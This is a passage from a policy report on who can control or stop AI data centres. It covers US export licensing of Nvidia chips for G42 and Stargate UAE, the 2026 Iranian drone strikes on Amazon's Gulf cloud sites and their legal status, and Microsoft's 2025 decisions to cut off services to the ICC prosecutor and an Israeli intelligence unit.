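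Reports differ on the framework's chip quota. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year in talks. Epoch AI says reported agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire that many.

Even then, six months passed before Commerce approved a large shipment. In November 2025 it authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100 MW data centre in each country. According to Just Security, officials first pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges and then attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the sale.

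These numbers show how much control a quota would have given Washington over the site's growth. If the approval meant 35,000 processors for each company:

- the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would need 70,000 processors, twice what Commerce had approved;
- the full gigawatt would need 350,000, or three and a half years of a 100,000-chip quota.

Later chips will each draw more power, so the site may need fewer. But with such a quota, American officials could have kept finished buildings half empty for years. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42.

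### What a licence can control

The exporter, such as Nvidia or a server maker, applies for the licence and tells the Commerce Department who will receive and use the chips. Commerce can refuse, approve fewer chips than requested, or approve with conditions. It keeps individual licences confidential, so outsiders don't know exactly what G42 had to accept in November.

Export licences give the US Commerce Department the most control before chips are delivered. A data hall can't operate without chips, and Commerce can block their delivery by not approving a licence. This requires no inspectors in Abu Dhabi and no cooperation from G42.

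A licence condition can also cover who uses the chips after they arrive. A customer in Beijing can rent a chip in Abu Dhabi over the internet, and ordinary export rules have not traditionally treated such remote use as an export, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. According to Just Security, the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in the UAE came from the licences themselves.

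Officials can also use licence conditions to monitor a site, for example by requiring the recipient to report its customers, account for every chip and admit inspectors. The UAE has its own duty to prevent smuggling, and Commerce has an export control officer in the country who works with local authorities. But an officer who relies on the host's goodwill has less leverage than one who can delay the next shipment.

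The need for spare parts gives Washington some power for as long as the site runs. Chips fail, and each replacement from abroad is another export. Assuming 5% fail each year, a site with 70,000 processors would need 3,500 replacements a year to stay the same size. An operator could store spares in case of a cut-off, or keep going with fewer machines.

A site that gets no new chips also falls behind. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have about 253,000 H100-equivalents, or 17% of Colossus 2's present capacity. If the capacity of the world's largest site kept growing 3.3-fold a year and Stargate UAE stayed the same, that share would drop to about 5% after a year. Refusing new chips could eventually keep the UAE from training frontier models, but it would not stop anyone from running existing models on the chips already there.

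The United States keeps some legal control over chips after delivery, whether or not the first sale needed a licence. Its rules cover sending them on to a third country and transferring them to another company within the UAE. G42 would therefore need permission to sell its processors to an unapproved Emirati firm. Renting that firm remote access would not be a transfer of the chips, because they would stay with G42.

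### The rule of July 2026

The new rule took effect on 10 July 2026, four days before its formal publication. Commerce did not have to invite public comments first, because the law that exempted the June order from ordinary administrative procedure also exempts rules like this one. Commerce credited the UAE with effective export controls and with helping the United States in its war against Iran.

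Commerce took the UAE off the missile list and moved it into the group that contains America's closest export-control partners. That would normally have ended enforcement of the chip licence for almost every buyer in the country. Instead, Commerce kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted the recipients it named:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | End date |
| --- | --- | --- |
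| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Emirati AI investment fund | No, but Commerce intends to review applications favourably | – |
| Everyone else, including Anthropic | No, unless Commerce adds them to the list | – |

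The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so G42 needs its own entry despite its close ties to the state. The rule extends the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only G42 and one cloud subsidiary, not Khazna. The omission may not matter if Khazna supplies only buildings and power, but it could if Khazna wanted to take delivery of chips in its own name.

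A delivery is exempt only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. Nvidia can ship chips to Oracle for OpenAI to use because both are on it. Anthropic would need approval or a licence to install its own chips in the UAE, as it has begun to do in other companies' buildings elsewhere. It could probably still rent machines from Amazon there, because Commerce generally defines an end user as the person abroad who receives and uses the goods, and an American company connecting over the internet does not fit that definition.

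A company that wants to join the list can ask Commerce for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. By contrast, nobody outside Commerce reviewed the Fable 5 letter.

The listed companies also remain subject to Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts sales according to who will use a product and how. It covers, among other things, weapons of mass destruction, foreign military intelligence and buyers that Commerce has blacklisted. An exporter that knew G42 was acquiring chips for a Chinese weapons programme would still need a licence. Part 744 also lets Commerce send the private "is informed" letters described in the previous section, so officials could reimpose a licence requirement on a particular transaction without amending the July rule.

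These limits are much narrower than the November conditions because they apply only to forbidden uses and users, while a licence can require the recipient to report on everybody. Officials also need some reason to suspect a problem before they can use Part 744, and they are less likely to learn of one if G42 no longer has to report.

It is unclear whether the November conditions still bind G42 for the first batch of chips. Just Security treats the old restrictions as gone, but Commerce did not cancel earlier licences in the July rule. In Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advised exporters to check whether they could restructure existing licensed shipments under the new terms. If the old conditions still apply, G42 could have stricter obligations for its first chips than for later purchases.

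### What "become U.S. companies" means

G42's approval lasts 270 days. In its introduction to the rule, Commerce says that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply again. (The law firm Skadden gives the date as 10 April in its summary by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, but the rule itself has 6 April.)

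Commerce doesn't define a US company. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, that they had never seen such a requirement. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) describes several ways G42 could meet it: registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board. Registration would take some paperwork and change little about who controls G42, while a majority sale would take control away from Sheikh Tahnoon. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised something close to a majority sale, with American investors owning most of G42.

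The binding part of the rule is stricter than the introduction. The approval will "automatically expire" on 6 April unless Commerce gives notice otherwise, and there is no stated exception for becoming American. So even if G42 reorganised itself completely, it would still need Commerce to act. If officials took the full 30 days to decide and another five to tell G42, the company would have to apply by 2 March to get an answer before the deadline. The July terms appear to be unchanged, and EnterpriseAM still described them as current in November.

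June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM in *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) that she expects Abu Dhabi to seek an extension rather than restructure G42. That seems likely, because one of G42's main selling points is "sovereign AI", computing that other governments can use without putting their data under a foreign power's laws. If G42 became an American company, American police with a warrant could demand the data it holds anywhere in the world, and governments that chose it to avoid American law would have little reason to stay.

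The deadline threatens G42's own cloud business more than Stargate UAE. If G42's approval lapsed, Oracle could buy the remaining chips and run them for OpenAI, since both companies' approvals have no end date. G42 would still own the buildings and collect rent, but it would lose its claim to the chips, the most valuable part of the site. G42 could also buy more chips before April, which would cover the first phase if Nvidia had enough to sell. But the buildings for the other 800 MW will probably not be ready until long afterwards, and stored chips lose value as newer ones come out.

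### Stopping the site, then and now

Suppose that American officials wanted to keep the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE from serving anyone. Their options, and those of the other parties, changed a great deal in a year:

| Who | December 2025 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce | Refuse licences for undelivered chips and enforce the conditions on delivered ones | End G42's approval for future deliveries, or put pressure on OpenAI and Oracle |
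| OpenAI and Oracle | Leave an unfinished project | Stop their service and withdraw OpenAI's models |
| G42 and Khazna | Stop construction | Cut off power to the machines or close the buildings |
| UAE government | Withhold electricity or permits | Cut off electricity or take over the site |

By December 2025 the Commerce Department had approved chips for about 100 MW, half of the first phase. It could then have stopped the other half by withholding further approval, which would have left the second building empty. It could also have suspended the first licence before the chips left. G42 would have had no right to be notified, and its best remedy would have been to negotiate, as it had for the previous six months.

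By December 2026, G42 could have bought all the chips for both buildings without asking the US Commerce Department for further permission. Commerce could quickly end G42's approval through the same procedure it used to grant it. But any chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, even if the US refused to sell more. The rule does not require G42 to return them or turn them off when the approval expires.

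American officials would have to act through OpenAI and Oracle instead. Both are American companies, so the government can give them orders, as it did Anthropic in June. Commerce's power over what Americans do abroad covers only certain activities, such as support for weapons or military intelligence, and officials would probably have to stretch it again. The president could also impose sanctions on G42 that barred American companies from working with it. That would be a drastic step against a company in which Microsoft has invested and whose owner is a senior official of a military partner.

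Even if OpenAI and Oracle obeyed an American order to stop the service, G42 would keep the buildings and any chips it owned. It would lose OpenAI's models if OpenAI deleted every copy of the weights from the site, but it could run openly available models or its own. To do so, it would need engineers who knew the system, since Oracle's would have left. The order could therefore interrupt the service quickly but could not guarantee that the machines would stay off.

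The UAE's position has improved over the same period. In 2025 it could only have delayed a project it badly wanted. Once the machines are running, it controls the territory, the electricity and the company that probably owns the chips. The head of the UAE's Cyber Security Council said in November that data centres must be protected as "sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He wanted that protection to cover every supplier with remote access to their systems. This is a sensible security policy, but it could also give the host government a say over how OpenAI and Oracle run their machines.

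### The case for licence-free chips

Supporters of the rule argue that the United States needs computing capacity faster than it can build it at home. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that American partners were coming to the UAE "because we are able to deliver now" (The National, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, 2026). He has chips and data centres to sell, but the delays in Texas and Memphis make the claim plausible. American developers would get more capacity, and Emirati investors and utilities would pay for much of it.

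Before the war with Iran, the UAE was only slightly faster than the United States at connecting a 100 MW data centre, taking an average of about 22 months against two years, according to a model that Just Security cites. A six-month wartime delay would make the UAE slower, at 28 months. If building and insurance costs also rose modestly, the returns in the model would be lower than those of an American site.

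The second argument is that a country that builds its AI industry on Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, while one that can't get American chips may turn to Chinese suppliers. The UAE's 2025 promise about China fits this argument, as do MGX's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also defended the rule and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

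Critics can answer that the UAE had no real alternative to American chips. According to EnterpriseAM, no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. If so, Washington could have kept the licences without losing the UAE as a partner. Just Security criticises the United States for giving up control over computing without getting new security commitments or visible concessions on China and Russia.

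The case for G42's approval depends heavily on how long the UAE would have put up with the licences. Emirati leaders were growing frustrated with the delays, and MGX has invested in a data centre near Paris with the French developer Mistral, which suggests that they want alternatives, though they don't have a good one yet. The time-limited approval is a reasonable compromise, since it relieves the frustration and forces both sides to talk again in a few months. But Commerce could have got the same result with fast licences that kept the conditions on remote access and reporting, and the arguments about capacity and loyalty give no reason to drop those conditions.

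The UAE would also have considerable bargaining power in a renewal. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, hosts American forces, and owns stakes in the companies that support the American stock market. If Washington threatened to cut off G42, it would have to consider what the UAE might withhold in response.

### Chinese customers, stolen weights and family money

The most practical objection is that Chinese companies could rent chips in the UAE that they are not allowed to buy. A Chinese laboratory might rent them through an innocuous-looking intermediary, and G42 might not look closely at who was behind it. American intelligence agencies have warned about the UAE's ties to China, and G42 has reportedly had links to the Chinese technology company Huawei.

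The rule's defenders can point to the 2025 framework, under which the UAE promised to prevent diversion and control access. G42 also has a strong commercial reason to comply until April, because it wants to keep its approval. The risk at Stargate UAE is small as long as OpenAI uses the whole cluster and Oracle helps to operate it. The risk is greater at G42's other sites, where G42 chooses the customers. An Emirati promise to check those customers is more credible if American officials can examine the records, and the licences were the officials' clearest means of requiring that access.

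Model weights could be stolen even if no Chinese customer ever gains access to the data centre. To serve ChatGPT from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load a model's weights onto machines there. Anyone who copied them could run the model anywhere, without OpenAI's safeguards and beyond the reach of any order like the one in June. A thief might break in over the network, bribe an engineer or tamper with the hardware. The UAE itself might also take the weights, since the man who controls G42 also oversees the country's security services.

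OpenAI has a strong incentive to protect its models, its most valuable property, and it can keep the best ones in the United States if it doubts the site's security. Cisco is supplying a "zero-trust" security system, which checks each user and device instead of trusting everything inside the building. These protections are useful, but OpenAI would be setting its own standard. A government might reasonably want a higher one, because a stolen model could also harm people who have no contract with OpenAI. Under a licence, Commerce could have required specific security measures and refused to approve more chips until G42 and Oracle adopted them.

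The third objection is about motive. Before the November approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. Just Security suggests that these ties may have helped bring about the July rule too.

The order of events does not prove that the money bought the chips. The approvals came late and fell well short of what G42 had sought, which one would not expect if a bribe had succeeded. Commerce had other reasons to reward the UAE, especially its help in the war. But when officials have a public reason and their president's family has a private interest, outsiders can't tell which decided the matter unless the officials publish their reasoning. Commerce published the rule without an assessment of the risk of Chinese access or stolen weights. It also hasn't published a test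 for what G42 must do by April. It could accept a token change of address or demand a sale, and the president's relatives would still be in business with the owner.

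## The 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war between Iran and the United States and Israel began, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's cloud sites in the UAE. The strikes showed that Iran could stop a data centre there by force, months before American officials made it easier to bring chips into the country in July. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

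These were ordinary cloud sites, where banks and delivery companies ran their systems. There is no public sign that anyone trained frontier models in them. But Stargate UAE is within range of the same weapons, and Iran has threatened it too.

### The strikes and the outage

At about 4:30 p.m. local time, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE and started a fire, according to an Amazon notice that 404 Media quoted. The fire department then cut the building's power, including its backup generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on. A local emergency service can therefore shut down a site too, at least while it is fighting a fire.

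Amazon confirmed almost 36 hours after the first impact that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) gives the text and time of that statement. Tom's Hardware dates all three strikes to 1 March, but The Stack reports that the Bahrain site went offline on 2 March.

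Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) summarises a more detailed internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. The document lists a direct hit on one building in Dubai, with 14 racks of servers out of service and another five affected. Water from the firefighting got in and the cooling failed. The document describes the hit on a second building as indirect, which doesn't quite match Amazon's public statement. Nineteen racks are a small part of a large data centre, so damage to the building and its cooling probably mattered more than damage to the servers.

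The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres that make up Amazon's UAE region. Amazon listed 25 interrupted services and 34 others with problems, including rented servers, storage and databases, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. Three large Emirati banks, two payments companies and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem reported disruption.

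Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again in late March, and in April Amazon lost a second group of data centres there, which made the whole region unavailable. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack and did not mention Amazon, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). Just Security treats the July hit as a fact, but Amazon had not confirmed it. Amazon's public status page could not show whether the missiles had hit, because it had marked the region as disrupted since 1 March.

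On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the three parts of its UAE region. It was still working on the other two UAE parts and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

### How cloud redundancy works, and where it failed

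Amazon divides its cloud into regions, such as the UAE, and each region into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres and its own power, cooling and network connections. If a fire or a power cut stops one zone, customers who keep copies of their systems in another can switch to those copies.

The zones in a region are typically within about 100 km of each other, so that a bank, for example, can keep two identical, up-to-date copies of its accounts without making every payment slow. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a database waits for a second copy 100 km away to confirm each change, the round trip adds about one millisecond. If the copy were 5,000 km away, in Europe, it would add about 50.

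This arrangement works well when zones fail independently. If each of three zones has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day, the chance that at least two fail on the same day is about three in a million, or once in roughly 900 years. But the calculation doesn't apply when an enemy chooses to hit two zones at once. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand".

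What customers could recover depended on where they kept their copies:

| Where the customer had copies | UAE, as of September | Bahrain, as of September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One zone | Unrecoverable in one zone; Amazon still working on the other two | Unrecoverable |
| Several zones in the region | Amazon still working on recovery | Unrecoverable |
| Another region, or a separate backup elsewhere | Recoverable | Recoverable |

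Having several zones in a region did not protect customers from the attacks, but being able to move to another region did. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that it had fully recovered. After the first zone failed in March, Amazon advised its Bahrain customers to leave, so most of them also moved in time.

Moving work to another region also requires free machines there. In an internal memo in the spring, Amazon told its teams to run as little as possible in the two damaged regions and said it was trying to "free and reserve as much capacity as possible" elsewhere, according to Republic World's *Amazon Confirms Damage to AWS Centres in Dubai, Bahrain* (2026). Amazon could probably find enough capacity for the banks of two small countries, but a frontier developer that lost hundreds of megawatts would find it much harder to replace them.

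### Why a training cluster is harder to duplicate

A developer can easily protect the results of a training run by sending copies elsewhere. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the unfinished model and the other numbers needed to resume. A checkpoint typically takes about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could send that to another continent in about 19 minutes. If a missile then destroyed the data centre, the developer would lose only the work done after that checkpoint.

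The training run would still need somewhere to continue. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a duplicate of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would cost $7.6 billion, and it would earn nothing if OpenAI kept it idle for emergencies. OpenAI could instead move the run to a site it already uses, but would have to stop other work there. It also could not easily use spare chips spread across a dozen ordinary data centres, because training needs very fast links between chips.

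Inference is more like ordinary cloud work. If Stargate UAE mainly handles requests from nearby countries, OpenAI could redirect them to Europe or the United States. Answers would be slightly slower, and everyone else would have less capacity.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. Iran and the United States signed but never ratified it, though governments widely accept its basic rules on targets as binding custom. An attacker may not deliberately attack a civilian object. A building becomes a military objective if it passes two tests:

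1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Data centres are hard to classify under the laws of war because one building can serve a bank and an army at once. The most detailed legal study of such cases is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding text that a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The manual concludes that computing infrastructure with both civilian and military uses is a military objective. It compares a shared network to a road network that carries both civilian and military vehicles. If an attacker can't know which part the military traffic will take, every part that traffic is reasonably likely to use can qualify as a military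 objective.

That reasoning could expose much of a cloud region to attack, because cloud software moves work between machines automatically. Some lawyers would limit it by assessing clearly separate parts of a site individually, so that one military server room would not make a whole campus a target.

A military objective still has some protection. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. But lawyers disagree about whether lost data and interrupted services count as harm. If only deaths, injuries and physical damage count, an attacker could take a country's banks offline without weighing that loss. This is a serious weakness in the protection of data centres, because few people work in them but a great many depend on their services.

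Iran justified the March attack by citing military use. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that Iran targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Taken literally, this is a poor defence, because the law requires an attacker to establish a building's role before striking it, but the wording may just be a clumsy translation. Tom's Hardware gives a clearer version of Iran's justification, that Amazon hosted American military work in Bahrain.

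Amazon declined to comment. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes had affected that use. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud work in facilities inside the United States, though contractors' data and non-operational data at the damaged sites might have been affected. Hosting routine office files would be a much weaker justification for attacking a data centre than hosting software that helps choose targets.

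On this evidence Iran has not shown that any of the buildings was a lawful target, nor is it certain that Iran aimed at every one. According to Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire* (2026), written a week after the attack, it was unclear whether the strikes were deliberate or collateral damage. Iran's justification for the July attack was weaker still. Iranian media called it retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026), but retaliation does not make a data centre a military objective. A separate question is whether Iran had any right to use force on Emirati or Bahraini territory at all.

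For frontier sites, the hardest legal question is whether training a model that an army later uses is an effective contribution to military action. Those who think it is could compare the site to an arms factory, and those who disagree could compare it to a university whose graduates sometimes join the army. The United States has long held that attackers may target a wider range of industries than most countries accept, including some that sustain a war economically. Iran could cite that view against American companies.

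### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. Being near the base increases the chance that a missile meant for it hits the data centre, though it does not make the data centre a military objective.

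Iran has also threatened companies connected with these sites. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 potential targets that included G42 and American technology companies. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments, funds and companies in the region not to give any "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that he accused of aiding invasions, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). He was trying to frighten landlords, investors and power companies into using powers that Iran lacks in Abu Dhabi, such as cancelling a lease or withholding a permit.

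Force is a fast but imprecise means of control. The June order against Anthropic removed two models and left the rest running, whereas Iran could not disable only the work it objected to. Its drones interrupted payments and food deliveries along with whatever the US military had there. Iran is not known to have warned Amazon before the first attack. Amazon's practical options were to repair the buildings, claim on any insurance that covered war, and rely on the host country's air defences.

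### What war does to the return on a Gulf data centre

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, built the model that Just Security used to compare Emirati and American sites. It covers a hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life, including construction, chips, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time needed to open. They tried two wartime scenarios, starting with the six-month delay already mentioned:

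| | Before the war | Short war | Long war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Return compared with the United States | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

They put the lifetime value of the American site at roughly $10 billion, so the gap is about $170 million in the short war and $780 million in the long one. Most of the damage probably comes from the delay, because speed has more weight in the model than any other factor except the site's revenue. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs in the two countries, but it did not model differences in how fast large sites connect to the grid. If both analyses are right, the UAE's main advantage was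 speed, which the war directly threatens.

The insurance assumption looks optimistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. That is 5%, ten times the rate in their short-war scenario. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, a 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion, so:

- at 0.5%, insuring all of it would cost $19 million a year;
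- at 5%, it would cost $190 million a year, about as much as the site earns in a month.

The lower rate, 0.5% a year, could still be reasonable if prices fall once the fighting stops. It is about twice what the same estimate implies for the period before the war. But at that rate, premiums would cover replacing a fully insured site only once in 200 years, before the insurer's own expenses. After the attacks on Amazon's data centres in the spring, few insurers would think the risk that low while Iran is still making threats.

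Insurance for the building may not cover the lost business. A 100 MW site losing nearly $200 million in revenue a month would lose about $1.3 billion over an outage of six and a half months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their wartime figures highly uncertain because there is little good data on the war's effects. The direction of the result is more reliable than the 1.7% figure.

Even so, companies have kept building. EnterpriseAM reported in October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had continued without broad stoppages, despite much higher insurance costs. Oracle has added sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and avoids disclosing all their locations, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). Alexander (2026) had finished an optimistic assessment just before the fighting began, and he still holds to it,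 as shown by his title, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*.

The model helps explain this confidence. In it, 5% more revenue raises a site's lifetime value by about 8.5%, while the short war reduces the UAE's position by only about five percentage points. A company that expects customers to take every chip it can install may accept the risk, particularly if the alternative is waiting for a grid connection in Texas.

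### Dispersal, hardening and air defence

The Emirati plan to disperse the 5 GW campus would leave the first gigawatt where it is, with some added protection. According to Reuters, officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, interceptors, jamming equipment, and halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

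If the UAE built five separate 1 GW sites, a strike that destroyed one would remove only a fifth of the capacity. But Amazon had already spread its UAE region over three zones, and Iran disabled two of them in the first attack. Every new site would also be within Iran's range and need its own defences. Separate sites suit inference, but they make it harder to use all the chips for one training run, as KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* points out.

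Hardening best protects the most expensive equipment. Servers and networking, about two thirds of a site's cost, can sit underground. Cooling equipment can't be fully buried because it has to release heat outside. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the investment model, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers could take a data centre fully offline. A hardened site might still go offline after an attack, but its owner would be replacing chillers instead of tens of thousands of chips. Hardening would also be expensive. If it doubled the $12 billion cost of a gigawatt site's buildings, land and utility works, the whole site would cost almost a third more.

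Air defence could stop some attacks, and Bahrain says it did so in July. But it has to work nearly every time, and a drone can cost far less than the missile that shoots it down. An interceptor battery is also a military objective, so putting one beside a data centre gives an enemy a lawful target next to it. Private operators would depend on the Emirati armed forces, and perhaps the American ones, to decide which sites to protect first.

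Together, these measures could probably make the Gulf acceptable again for inference and ordinary cloud services if the fighting stays intermittent. They seem less adequate for a single huge training cluster, which is much less useful if divided. They also add cost and may cause delays, which would weaken the UAE's main advantage, speed.

Keeping a copy in another country is the surest protection for data. Oracle's Cormac Watters told The National that customers now ask about a "digital embassy", which lets a provider move a government's or company's cloud abroad while the home country keeps control of it. Banks and some other customers would need their regulators' approval. A copy abroad is safe from a strike on Abu Dhabi, but it is on another government's territory. Watters said customers ask first about sovereignty, including who has "the big kill switch".

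## Microsoft's data centres in Europe: foreign law and the operator's own decisions

Moving a backup from the Gulf to Europe takes it out of range of Iranian drones, but probably leaves it with an American company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market, according to Philippe Latombe, who chaired the French inquiry recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). When one of these companies runs a site in Amsterdam, it has to obey Dutch law as well as the American law that applies to it wherever it operates.

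Three episodes from 2025 show what that means in practice. All three concern Microsoft's general cloud services, such as email and file storage, and nobody is known to have trained a frontier model on the machines involved. They matter for AI because Microsoft also runs frontier compute sites, which are subject to the same American laws and similar contracts.

### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the court in The Hague that tries war crimes. Such sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the person named. The government can impose them without a judge's approval, and they apply whether the company's servers are in Virginia or the Netherlands.

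On 15 May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (quoted on the Nexa mailing list, 2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later denied to reporters that the company had stopped serving the court, according to Justice Info's *Life under sanctions*.

Both statements could be true if Microsoft disconnected Khan but kept serving the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* says that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account. But Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* says that, according to Microsoft, the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton.

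Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that ending the service was the court's decision, "not Microsoft's", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). When one MP replied that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and so Khan was cut off, Milward answered, "We did," then added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises The Register's report.

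The correction makes it unlikely that the court acted alone, though it is still unclear who disabled the account. In either case, the pressure came from the sanctions. If the court had refused to remove Khan, Microsoft would have had to disconnect him itself or risk breaking American law. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft planned to leave such decisions to the customer in future. Microsoft would then avoid the embarrassment of cutting someone off, but the sanctions would still apply.

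### The intelligence unit's storage

In the second case, Microsoft itself chose to end a service. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), the unit was collecting vast numbers of calls from Gaza and the West Bank every day.

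Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It now hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. They did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy.

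On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the records supported "elements" of the Guardian's report. The records showed that the Israeli defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith presented this as an ordinary commercial decision: "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer to our customers."

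Microsoft has not confirmed what the stored files contained, and its public statements refer only to a unit of the defence ministry. The claim that the files were recordings of civilians' calls is based on the journalists' sources. Smith acknowledged that those sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises.

Microsoft probably acted too late to stop the unit from keeping its recordings. It disabled the services 50 days after the Guardian's story, but the unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud next, according to Guardian reporting in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian.

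Microsoft's authority came from its terms of service, which ban using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the ministry had a chance to show that it had followed the terms, but does not say whether this was before the cut-off. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI translation. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups wanted Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies.

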